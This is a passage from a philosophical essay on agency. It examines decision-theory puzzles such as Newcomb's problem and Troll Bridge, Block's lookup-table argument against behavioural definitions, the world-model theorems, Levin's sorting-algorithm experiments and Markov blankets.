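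Defenders of causal decision theory have made a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that it rewards irrationality, and David Lewis and James Joyce later defended the same view. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a problem that does reward irrationality, in which a predictor rewards only followers of "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the action that comes first in the alphabet. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because she responds to what people will choose, however they arrive at it. Someone who took one box because "one" comes before "two" in the alphabet would also get the million.

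They also have an argument that doesn't presuppose FDT. It compares Newcomb's problem with an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Gibbard and Harper thought that taking one box was irrational in the same way as giving up smoking in this world, since neither changes the thing one cares about. But a follower of causal decision theory would eagerly make a binding promise to take one box, if he could do so before the prediction, and would refuse to make a binding promise not to smoke. The two problems therefore differ by his own standards. He can reply that the promise would influence the prediction, whereas his choice in front of the boxes comes too late. The argument therefore supports being the sort of person who takes one box more clearly than it supports taking one box after the prediction has been made. Still, it shows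 that counting Newcomb's problem as fair isn't just a way of favouring FDT.

The harder objection is that FDT loses some problems that meet the definition. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a game that punishes anyone who does the same as a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows FDT. For example, players might win $100 for pressing whichever of two buttons the copy doesn't press. Anyone who can predict the copy's choice wins, but Fiona always loses because she and the copy press the same button. The game still meets the definition because the payoff depends only on which button a player presses. *Problematic Problems for TDT* had raised the same difficulty for an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's, using a predictor that simulates a follower of the theory. It asks in what sense such problems are unfair if Newcomb's problem is fair, given that causal decision theorists also accuse Newcomb's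 predictor of "rewarding irrationality."

Yudkowsky and Soares call Fiona's game intuitively unfair and suggest comparing her result with that of Carl, who follows causal decision theory, in a game that punishes people for acting like Carl. They admit that they don't know a principled way to convert one game into the other. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a later defence of their theory, argues that people who object to the idea of fair problems would never examine another way of making decisions so strictly. Even if that is true, it wouldn't establish which problems are fair.

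There is a good argument for the definition itself. We can ask which action is best only if each action has its own payoff, regardless of who takes it. For this reason, Benson-Tilsen assumes that any two agents who do the same thing in a universe get the same utility, and his theorem relies on this assumption. The condition also excludes problems that would favour FDT, such as a prize for following it. But the only reason so far for excluding Fiona's game is that FDT loses it, which makes the exclusion monster-barring. It would be better to accept the game as fair and weaken the claim. No theory that always settles on a definite action can do best in every fair problem, since one can build a game of this kind around whatever action it chooses.

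The first version of Troll Bridge is fair by the same definition. The payoff depends on whether the agent crosses and on whether PA is consistent, and PA's consistency has nothing to do with the agent. A program that always crosses gets 10. In other versions, the payoff also depends on why the agent crosses. When a reader pointed out that the original argument fails for an agent that crosses whenever it finds no proofs, Demski had the troll blow up the bridge in that case too. The troll in the probabilistic version also reacts to the rule that made the agent cross. But we can replace it with the original troll if the agent assigns probability 0 only to statements that PA refutes. If the agent then crossed under the chicken rule, PA would have proved that it doesn't cross. PA could also prove that it does cross, since the rule requires it, so PA would be inconsistent. The original troll would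 therefore blow up the bridge, and the argument would work as before. So neither the proof-based agent nor the probabilistic one can be defended by calling the troll unfair.

### Logical counterfactuals

The remaining response is that proof is the wrong guide to what would happen if the agent acted differently. The five-and-ten argument and Troll Bridge both rely on the lemma that an action's consequences are whatever one can prove by assuming one takes it. The chicken rule keeps this lemma and is meant to prevent the cases in which it does harm.

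Demski compares the agent at the bridge to someone who gives up smoking in the smoking lesion problem, because both treat their own action as evidence of a hidden defect. One of his readers thought the agent's conditional would be correct for an onlooker who knew the agent's code. If the onlooker saw the agent start to cross, they should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But the agent is deciding what to do, and its crossing would not *make* PA inconsistent.

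This distinction is hard to turn into a definition. A reader of Slepnev's post suggested treating a conditional as silly if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its "if" part. Slepnev answered that he could defeat any such test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presented the original, purely mathematical form of Troll Bridge as a counterexample to another proposal based on proof length.

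FDT also needs an account of logical counterfactuals, because its agents ask what the world would be like if their decision procedure had a different output. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that this is a much bigger supposition than it seems. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Taking both boxes would give her $1,001,000. But FDT tells her to consider what would be the case if FDT recommended taking both, which is a supposition about everyone who has ever followed the theory, not only about her present choice. Yudkowsky and Soares list finding out which things depend on a decision procedure as the main open problem for their theory, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) reports that there was still no method for detecting such dependencies from data. Without an account of them, FDT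 gives no definite answer to Troll Bridge, because the answer depends on whether PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had crossed.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposes to stop looking for a single correct procedure. People can reasonably hold very different probabilities as long as they obey a few coherence rules, and he thinks the same may be true of beliefs about what would happen. In his replies to readers of *Troll Bridge*, he adds that these beliefs must match what happens when the agent does take the action. An agent that has crossed many similar bridges safely may expect 10 from crossing, even on the supposition that PA proves it would get −10. It would then cross despite such a proof, so it no longer follows that only an inconsistent PA or the chicken rule could make it cross. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't apply, and the agent never finds the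 proof.

One critic worried that the agent would rely on an expectation it could prove false. Demski accepted this consequence, because any agent whose expectations always follow its proofs will refuse to cross. In Lakatos's terms, he has found the guilty lemma and given it up. The change also deals with the five-and-ten problem, since an agent that has taken 10 dollars before will expect to get 10 dollars. But experience constrains only beliefs about actions that the agent sometimes takes, so Demski's requirement allows almost any expectation about an action it has never taken.

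Researchers have also moved away from agents that act only on proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents keep their properties over time. Earlier work on this question used agents that had to prove that their actions met certain criteria, and Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle. *Understanding Trust* instead uses agents that maximise expected utility, because Stuart Armstrong had noticed that this obstacle disappears for them. But probabilities don't remove every difficulty of this kind, since the second agent at the bridge also maximised expected utility.

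## The lookup table that behaves like an agent

An agent that searches for proofs and one that weighs probabilities can make exactly the same choices. Many definitions of agency exclude such differences by design and depend only on behaviour. They are therefore open to the counterexample of a machine that does everything an agent would do but looks up each action in a list.

### Block's machine

The counterexample comes from a debate about intelligence. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block examined a definition based on the test, under which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He made the definition as strong as he could before attacking it. He left out the judge, because judges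 are easy to fool, and defined intelligence as a *capacity* so that people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid still count as intelligent.

Block then imagined a test that lasts an hour. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in that time, so a large enough team could in principle write down every conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. The team might choose the replies by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge answers, the machine picks again from the conversations that still match. It can reply sensibly to anything, so it is intelligent by the definition, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

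If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. But he adds that an identical machine would be no more intelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, without programmers. He denies that it is intelligent because its way of producing replies is too simple. He doesn't require intelligent beings to think as we do, and would accept Martians whose minds worked quite differently.

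The counterpart for agency is a table that lists every sequence of observations an agent could have in its lifetime, along with the action the agent would take next. A machine that follows the table does what the agent would do in every possible situation, without beliefs, goals or plans. Block extended his own argument in this direction by pointing out that an intelligent being could have senses that deliver only finitely many different signals, such as eyes that register a grid of black and white dots.

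The tests that ruled out the bottle cap don't rule out the lookup table. The table responds to every disturbance as the agent would, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the two the same score because it depends only on behavior. A definition that requires internal search does rule out the table, but we would need a reason to require search other than that it excludes the table.

### The size of the table

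Suppose conversations use a vocabulary of 1,000 words. There are 1,000^100 = 10^300 possible sequences of 100 words, but only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A machine that stored one sequence in each atom could hold every 26-word sequence, but not every 27-word sequence.

Most sequences of words are nonsense, but leaving them out doesn't shrink the table much. Block took an estimate that there are 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposed that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 conversations. He suggested saving space by using Basic English, which has 850 words. In the first example, this would let the machine store sequences of 27 words instead of 26. He also suggested storing the conversations as a tree, with only one reply to each thing the judge might say. Then only the judge's 50 sentences add branches,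 but there are still 10^750 of them.

A table of actions grows in the same way. If an agent gets one yes-or-no observation per step, the number of possible histories doubles each time, and after 266 steps it exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

Block didn't think this mattered. The definition was meant as an account of what intelligence *is*, so he held that an unintelligent machine that satisfies it only has to be logically possible to refute it.

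### Shieber's repair

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calls the possibility of memorised answers the best argument against behavioural tests of intelligence (*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, 2015). But he also thinks that a machine's passing the Turing test would be powerful evidence of intelligence. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) tries to reconcile the two views by requiring that the machine's storage not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

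Shieber's argument borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. A questioner tests a claim by asking unpredictable questions, which someone making a false claim could answer only by luck, instead of reading a complete proof. The questioner can make a mistake as unlikely as they want by asking more questions. Suppose a machine has stored replies to 10^80 sequences of words, and the judge types one of the 10^300 sequences of 100 words at random. The chance that the machine has a reply ready is 1 in 10^220. Real judges ask questions that make sense, but on Block's figures even six sentences from the judge allow 10^90 possibilities. If the machine keeps replying sensibly, it is almost certainly not looking up its replies. Shieber concludes that the test can itself show that a machine meets the extra conditions philosophers place on intelligence, if we accept overwhelming probability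 in place of logical proof.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber asks how long a test a memorizing machine could pass under the laws of physics. He first bases his estimate on the age of the universe, then shortens it by allowing for communication time. If the machine must answer within a minute, no part of its memory can be more than 30 light-seconds away, since a signal has to get there and back. A ball of ordinary solid matter of that radius contains roughly 10^59 atoms, enough to store every sequence of 19 words. Allowing for communication time also lets him drop his last assumption that could have been false under the same laws of nature.

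One can object that a concept should also give the right answer in merely possible cases. Block imagined a universe in which matter is infinitely divisible and creatures the size of electrons keep the records, and argued that human psychology could be the same there as here. Shieber replies that we should ask what the laws of nature allow. They rule out a memorising machine that passes a test of reasonable length, so imagining one gives us no reason to doubt a machine that does pass.

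Block and Shieber answer different questions. Block refuted a claim about what intelligence is, while Shieber defended a claim about what we can learn from a test. Shieber's claim only has to hold for physically possible machines, because those are the only ones anyone can test.

Block had already considered a similar amendment from Dennett, which required an intelligent system to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. He called it ad hoc, and also a capitulation because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. The charge of capitulation is fair, but Shieber's bound isn't ad hoc, because his proof uses it. The judge can infer that the machine isn't looking up its replies only if the machine can't have stored them all.

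Block also argued that if intelligent systems must avoid exponential growth altogether, human beings may not qualify, because our own methods may only postpone it. But if postponing it is enough, the table may qualify. Shieber's estimates resolve the second problem, because they imply that a table can postpone this growth for only a sentence or two.

The bound also excludes tables with gaps and machines that store a fixed share of their replies and generate the rest, since their storage grows as fast as the full table's. It doesn't exclude another of Block's machines, which works out what you would type by computing the movements of every particle in your body. This machine needs no more apparatus to run for a year than for an hour. Block thinks it isn't intelligent either, though he admits he only sketches an argument. Intuitions about this case are much less firm than about the table, because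 the machine computes every step in your brain. It is therefore not clear that the bound should exclude the simulation.

### Does agent-like behaviour need an agent inside?

Shieber's bound shows that a small machine that behaves well isn't a lookup table, but it doesn't show what the machine is. In 2019 the researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Agent structure problem*, a short history of the question, describes it as a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system that behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one.

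Garrabrant didn't accept the table as a direct counterexample, because it may be impossible to produce the right table without an agent to search for it. Nor did he accept a program that prints every possible table, since picking out the right one might require an agent. His longer conjecture is that there must be agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history or in the process that brought it to our attention.

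This resembles Kenton and colleagues' decision to count the thermostat's designers as part of the agent. It could also make the conjecture empty. Every program we discuss has come to the attention of a human being, who is an agent, so every program would satisfy the last condition. To avoid this, we must require that an agent selected the program *for* its behaviour. The conjecture is then that whenever we find a table that behaves like an agent, we can also find whatever filled it in or picked it out. Block's accidental machine is no exception in practice, because nobody would come across such an improbable object without searching for it.

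John Wentworth published his own version in 2022, in *Clarifying the agent like structure problem*, and offered a bounty for progress. His version concerns systems that reliably steer distant parts of the world into a small set of states. One commenter suggested two possible counterexamples, a nuclear bomb and a virus that makes a whole population cough, but noted that the disordered states a bomb produces may not be a small set. Flint had excluded the universe from his optimising systems for the same reason. The virus is harder to exclude. Most viruses weren't built by anyone, so pointing to a builder doesn't exclude them, and no limit on size will help because viruses are tiny.

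Alex Altair tried to turn the question into a theorem in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). Roughly, the theorem would state that if a program performs well in a wide range of environments and is shorter than some limit, its structure must be close to an agent's. The limit excludes the table because the table needs exponentially more rows the longer it runs, while an agent's program can stay the same length.

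Altair admitted that this was not yet even a conjecture, because the definitions still had big holes in them, so we can't say whether a proof would use the limit on length. The limit would exclude not only tables but also a good planner with a vast amount of irrelevant code attached, even though deleting that code wouldn't change what the planner does. It would also allow some programs that are not agents, such as Barnett's key collector, which follows a short rule. The range of environments would have to be wide enough that such rules fail, and this condition would probably matter more than the limit on length.

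Altair expected that if an intuitive criterion of good performance implied a particular structure, this would be a strong reason to define an agent by that structure. The definition would be a proof-generated concept in Lakatos's sense, but the implication would have to be proved first.

### What long-term goals require

A proof does exist for one thing people expect to find in an agent, a model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes a world with finitely many states and at least two possible actions. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent always sees the current state. It chooses its action from its history and a goal that somebody gives it, without randomness.

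A goal is a series of subgoals or a choice between several such series. One series might be to reach the kitchen eventually and then turn on the dishwasher at the next step. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest series. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so a perfect agent has δ = 0.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that for n greater than 1, one can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with

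|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is one half and a perfect agent can handle goals of depth 201, the estimate is off by at most 0.05. An agent that is only a tenth as likely to succeed as a perfect one must handle goals of depth 2,001 to guarantee the same accuracy. The estimate can still miss rare events. If P is 0.001, the error for a perfect agent at depth 201 is guaranteed only to be at most about 0.003, which is three times P.

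In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it with probability 0.3. The agent presses button A or button B, then pushes the door ten times. If it pressed A, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it pressed B, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times.

| k | Chance of success after A | Chance of success after B | Better button |
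|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | B |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | B |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | A |

A perfect agent switches from B to A when k reaches 3, and 3 out of 10 is the probability we wanted to find. A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, which is why δ appears in the bound. More pushes let us locate the switch more precisely but make the goal deeper, which is why n appears. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of the world.

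The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem to find out whether such agents really need no model or whether the first proof had simply failed to cover them. Suppose two buttons each turn on a lamp with the same probability. An agent whose goal is to light the lamp at the next step does equally well with either button, whether that probability is 1 per cent or 99 per cent, so we can't infer the probability from its choice. The second theorem shows that the first is limited by a real difference between agents. This is better than most exception-barring, in which nobody checks whether the claim fails in the excluded cases.

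The theorem applies to the lookup table. The method uses only the agent's choices, so it extracts the same model from a table that makes the same choices. A table that handles only the goals used in the proof need not be large. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has at most 2,000 probabilities to find. With 100 values of k for each, 200,000 entries are enough to record every choice between the buttons, and another 400 can give the action to take from each state to reach any other. Under the theorem, such a table counts as containing a world model, which is reasonable because the probabilities can be read off from the points where its entries switch.

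So the theorem is about what information a system's behaviour contains, whereas Garrabrant asked about the system's structure. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that an agent uses the model to plan. Still, they prove more than Conant and Ashby's (1970) theorem, which people often quote as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of it". Under that theorem, a fixed rule for choosing actions counts as a model even if it always gives the same action. The model Richens and colleagues extract can predict what the world will do next.

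They also tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated world of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the competence condition, but the average error of the extracted model still fell to about 0.03 for the agents with the most training. These agents were built with an explicit world model, so the experiment tested whether the method can find a model, not whether agents need one.

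### Extensions and criticisms from 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half, and to agents that can't fully observe the world. In the proof, the agent needs knowledge only to choose which button to press first. After that, it can wander at random and still have the best possible chance of success, because there is no time limit and it will reach the door eventually. The extension also requires goals to be stated in terms of the true state of the world. If all states look the same and the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

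*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the condition on competence. It proves that any less-than-optimal agent that looks only at the current state and the goal will do arbitrarily badly on some sufficiently deep goal. This is consistent with the result of Richens and colleagues, who fix the depth in advance and whose proof needs only a small set of goals, but it suggests that few real agents are uniformly competent at great depth. Lu and colleagues therefore test each transition separately, so that skill with the door is evidence only of knowledge about the door. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can certify an agent's knowledge of a world we already understand but can't discover the probabilities of an unknown one. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) drops the demand for generality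 and measures how much information about the world is in a policy that is optimal for a single reward.

Two other papers come closer to the question of structure. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that an agent that does well on average at certain prediction tasks must have a memory that separates histories requiring different predictions. The full lookup table passes this test too, because it has a separate row for every history. Goldie and Richens (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, extract a world model from an agent's Q-values, its stored estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring. A bare table of actions has no Q-values to examine. One of their agents had learned to move a simulated arm to chosen positions. They trained new policies entirely inside the model extracted from this agent, and these policies were nearly optimal at goals involving velocity,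 which the agent had never practised.

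## Extending agency to cells, sorting programs and anything with a boundary

Flint let a ball rolling into a valley count as a weak optimising system instead of changing his definition to exclude it. Some researchers go much further and count cells, sorting programs or anything with a statistical boundary as agents of some kind. They take the surprising cases as evidence that the old concept was too narrow.

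Near the end of the dialogue, Lakatos has Pi distinguish two ways of stretching a concept. In naive stretching, people apply a word to new things before any theory explains them, as the first critics of Euler's formula did with picture frames and cylinders. In theoretical stretching, a theory both produces the new cases and explains them, as Zeta's gluing did with the picture frame. Pi uses "freak" for a case that no theory produces, such as the cylinder, which has no vertex for the pupils' theory to start from. Pi distrusts freaks because they may belong to a different theory or be plain mistakes, but Theta thinks they may force mathematicians to build a new theory. Arthur Cayley and Johann Listing each built one in 1861, after allowing edges without vertices.

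Kappa then shows that if concepts can be stretched without limit, any theorem can be refuted. Gamma challenges him to refute the finished theorem with all its conditions in place, and he does so by stretching the meaning of "stretching". He says the twin tetrahedra that share an edge will lie flat if one splits that edge in two while stretching them. Gamma protests that this is tearing, and Kappa calls the objection narrow and dogmatic. Theta proposes stretching some terms and holding the others fixed. The same precaution makes sense for agency, because if "goal" and "infer" widen along with "agent", nothing could show that a cell is not an agent.

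### Cells and tissues

One of the developmental biologist Michael Levin's two main arguments for extending agency to cells and tissues is that each of us was once an egg cell, "a little blob of chemistry", and gradually became a thinking person (Footnotes2Plato, *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin’s New Paradigm Biology*, 2024). This doesn't show that the egg cell already had a little agency, because an ability can develop gradually from none at all, as the ability to read does.

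Levin's other argument is practical. If attributing agency to a system helps us predict its behaviour in experiments, he sees no reason not to. He treats words like "machine" as advice about how to deal with something. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, he recommends hiring only orthopaedic surgeons who think of the body as a machine, and only psychotherapists who don't. There he also credits thermostats with "nano-goals" and, like Dennett, puts them at the bottom of a scale instead of off it.

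The practical argument depends on successful predictions, and biology offers some candidates. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, recount that when experimenters scrambled the facial features of tadpoles, the features moved into their correct places as the tadpoles became frogs. A tail grafted on to an animal's flank slowly turned into a limb, which suits the new position better. If each part of the face followed a fixed path, a scrambled tadpole would become a scrambled frog. Someone who asks what state the tissue is trying to reach will predict the correct result, and will think of moving the parts to test that prediction.

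This improves on the fixed path, but the more modest concept of feedback gives us most of the improvement. An engineer would say that the tissue corrects errors by feedback, as a thermostat does. Zhang and colleagues use "goal" in much the same sense, for a target state that a system can reach despite a range of challenges. To show that "agent" adds something, Levin would need a case in which treating a system as an agent lets us predict a result that treating it as a feedback system does not.

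Biologists disagree about whether such cases exist. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne argue that current biology doesn't support the claim that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain the agency of organisms, and that the claim is unsound. Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, agrees that such a bold claim would need strong evidence but thinks their target is too broad. Levin's practical argument doesn't depend on the claim, since a description can be useful even if a mechanism explains everything. Bourrat and Barron (2026) take a middle position in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, saying that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than step-by-step ones, take less computation and suggest hypotheses about how something works, but also risk leaving things out.

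In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) try to give the extension a firmer basis by defining biological intelligence as efficiency in searching a space of problems. This moves towards theoretical stretching, because the measured efficiency can be lower than the extension's supporters hoped. As with Yudkowsky's bits, though, the result will depend on who chooses the space.

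### Sorting numbers with broken parts

Living cells are so complicated that an unknown mechanism might explain whatever they do. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for unexpected abilities in sorting algorithms, whose steps are fully known. Normally a central program compares numbers and swaps them into order. In the new versions, each number is a "cell" that follows its own rule. A bubble-sort cell swaps with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. An insertion-sort cell swaps only with its left neighbour, once the cells to its left are in order. A selection-sort cell moves to a target position, which may be far away, unless a smaller number is already there, in which case its target shifts one place to the right.

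The experimenters also froze some of the cells so that they never started a swap. In one condition other cells could still move a frozen cell, and in the other nothing could. They counted an error wherever a number was smaller than the one to its left, and averaged the number of errors left at the end of each run over 100 runs.

| Frozen cells | Bubble, movable | Selection, movable | Bubble, immovable | Selection, immovable |
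|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 4.36 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 13.24 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

All of the new versions left fewer errors than the traditional ones, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that they tolerate damage better. But the error count can be low even when the list is badly sorted. A bubble-sort cell can swap only with its neighbours, so it can never pass an immovable cell. If that cell is in the middle of a list of 100, each side sorts itself, and about half of the other 99 numbers remain stuck on the wrong side. Errors can occur only next to the frozen cell, so there are at most two. The averages of just under 2, 4 and 6 are what we would expect from a list that has broken into separately sorted pieces. Selection-sort cells can pass a frozen cell because they can swap over long distances. Only the frozen cell is left out of place, which explains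 why there is about one error for each.

Zhang and colleagues put more weight on what they call delayed gratification, moving away from a goal in order to reach it later. William James had used this to tell intelligence from mere attraction. Two magnets separated by a piece of wood just press against it, whereas Romeo finds a way round the wall to Juliet. Zhang and colleagues measured it by tracking the share of cells in the right order relative to their left neighbour. A 10-point fall in this share followed by a 12.4-point rise gave a score of 0.24. For bubble sort, the average score rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. For insertion sort, it rose from 1.10 to 1.19. Zhang and colleagues infer that these programs backtrack more when they meet defects, and so are not backtracking at random. But the traditional versions also backtracked, and selection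 sort showed no clear trend.

Whether the algorithms backtrack depends on how one measures progress. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in order. Bubble sort may swap the 4 and the 1, giving 2, 1, 4, 3, which leaves only one neighbouring pair in order. By that measure the swap is a setback, but if we count all pairs, neighbours or not, the number in the wrong order falls from three to two. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order always lowers this count by exactly one, whether or not other cells are frozen, so by this measure neither bubble sort nor insertion sort ever takes a step back. Calling this "delayed gratification" stretches the term as far as Kappa stretched "stretching". The only algorithm that gets past an immovable cell doesn't show the trend.

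Zhang and colleagues also gave different cells in the same list different algorithms, and the list still ended up sorted. The study's other surprise was that cells with the same algorithm tended to cluster during sorting, although no cell could detect which algorithm another was using. In the controls, the two types differed only in name. The scores give the share of cells whose neighbour was of the same type, which was about 0.5 at the start.

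| Mixture | Peak with different algorithms | Peak in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The effect is real, but comparing it with 0.5 overstates its size. Zhang and colleagues also offer an ordinary explanation: cells with the faster algorithm reach their places first and so sit side by side for a while. To test this, they used lists with many repeated numbers, where clusters could survive the sorting. Clusters lasted to the end only in the two mixtures that included selection sort, which needs less than half as many swaps as the other algorithms. Zhang and colleagues accept that speed can explain this, but they also describe the clustering as aiming for a particular value, such as 0.69. To show that this is a goal by their own definition, they would have to break up the clusters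 and see whether the clusters formed again.

In a forum post titled *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, a user called vladiim, drawing on a podcast by Brett Hall, objects that the study renames familiar behaviour. Vladiim argues that once every number follows its own local rule, the program is a simulation of many interacting parts and no longer the original algorithm. People have known since John Conway's Game of Life in 1970 that simple local rules can produce elaborate patterns. Zhang and colleagues had already conceded that "there is no magic here", but they argue that we often need other concepts to predict such patterns before they appear.

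The sorting paper makes one prediction about living things. If stem cells from two species of flatworm were mixed in one body, they would form a patchwork, with each patch belonging to one species, even if nothing made similar cells stick together. An experiment could confirm this. But the prediction comes from running the simulation, and someone who regarded the simulated cells as numbers in a list could have made it too. The explanation by speed suggests a more exact version, in which the patches last only if one species' cells settle faster than the other's. The wider concept of agency may have prompted the experiment, but the prediction does not depend on that concept.

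### Markov blankets

Levin and Goldstein discussed these results with the neuroscientist Karl Friston in an episode of the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*. Friston's free energy principle extends the vocabulary of agency further. Roughly, it holds that we can describe anything that stays distinct from its surroundings as if it predicts what will affect it and acts to make those predictions come true. Friston calls this active inference.

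The principle needs a way to say where a thing ends, and it uses a *Markov blanket*, a term that Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for use in statistics. Let μ be the states inside the thing, η the states outside it and b the states between them. The states b are a Markov blanket if

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b).

Once we know the state of a system's Markov blanket, learning about the outside adds nothing to what we know about the inside. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) gives the cell membrane as an intuitive example, since everything that passes between a cell and its surroundings goes through it.

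Very simple things also have blankets. Imagine three balls in a row. One spring joins the left ball to the middle one, an equal spring joins the middle ball to the right one, and a third ties the middle ball to a post. Air molecules jostle all three. If η, b and μ are the distances of the left, middle and right balls from their resting places, then in suitable units the probability of any arrangement is proportional to

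exp( −½ [ b² + (η − b)² + (μ − b)² ] ).

The outer balls tend to move together, with a correlation of one half. But no term contains both η and μ, so once we know where the middle ball is, the left ball's position doesn't help us predict the right ball's. This makes the middle ball a Markov blanket. For bell-shaped distributions like this one, *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* shows that having a blanket means having zeros in the right places in a table of direct dependencies. Any object whose inside has no direct link to its surroundings is likely to come close to having one.

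Once a system has a boundary, it is easy to attribute a belief to it. For any given position of the middle ball, the average position of the right ball is also the best estimate of where the left ball is, so we can say that the right ball "infers" the position of the left one through the middle one. The mathematics is correct, but it describes only two things that respond to the same influence.

Friston's account of action requires more than a Markov blanket. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) divides the blanket into sensory states, which the outside influences, and active states, which it does not. *Markov Blankets in the Brain* (2020) adds that internal states do not influence the sensory ones. Springs pull both ways, so the middle ball is neither sensory nor active. Other papers drop the restriction, at least in their summaries. According to *From Artificial Intelligence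 to Active Inference* (2025), any system with a Markov blanket can be shown to engage in active inference. That would include the ball, so saying that a bacterium engages in active inference would not distinguish it from the ball.

Bruineberg, Dolega, Dewhurst and Baltieri made the best-known objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are tools for reasoning about a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world, and warn against using the first to draw conclusions about the second. With the balls, for example, we could equally well call the left one the inside and the right one the outside, and then the left one would be doing the inferring. The blanket is the same either way, so we can't use it to determine which side is the agent.

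Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcome the distinction but reply that a continuum runs from useful tools to real boundaries. This is plausible, since scientists have often treated something as a convenient device and later found reasons to think it real. But having a blanket isn't such a reason, because the convenient device has one too.

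Critics have also raised the opposite problem, that blankets may be missing where the theory needs them. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* is about things that persist while exchanging energy with their surroundings, as organisms do. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) examines two standard models of systems that never settle into equilibrium, and questions the assumption that a blanket appears whenever the inside and outside have no direct connection. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) answers that blankets may be rare in small systems but are ubiquitous in large ones, which include most physical systems. It adds that one can measure how far a system is from having a blanket, and that the principle applies to "things", which are defined by stipulation in terms of blankets.

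A stipulation like this resembles Alpha's Def. P, so it must be justified by its consequences. The most promising work concerns objects in general. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) looks for blankets in data on how a system changes over time, and groups objects into types by how their blankets behave. If this method finds objects that physicists had missed, the wider concept will have predicted something. But the method would put an agent and a lookup table with the same outward behaviour into the same type, so this would be a discovery about objects that didn't change our understanding of agency.

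### What organisms have that balls and lists lack

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's 2009 definition, which Abel and colleagues took as their starting point, is narrower. An agent must maintain its *individuality* through its own activity. Its interactions with the world must have an *asymmetry*, in that the agent regulates them and is not merely acted upon. It must also have *norms*, by which its actions can go well or badly for the agent itself.

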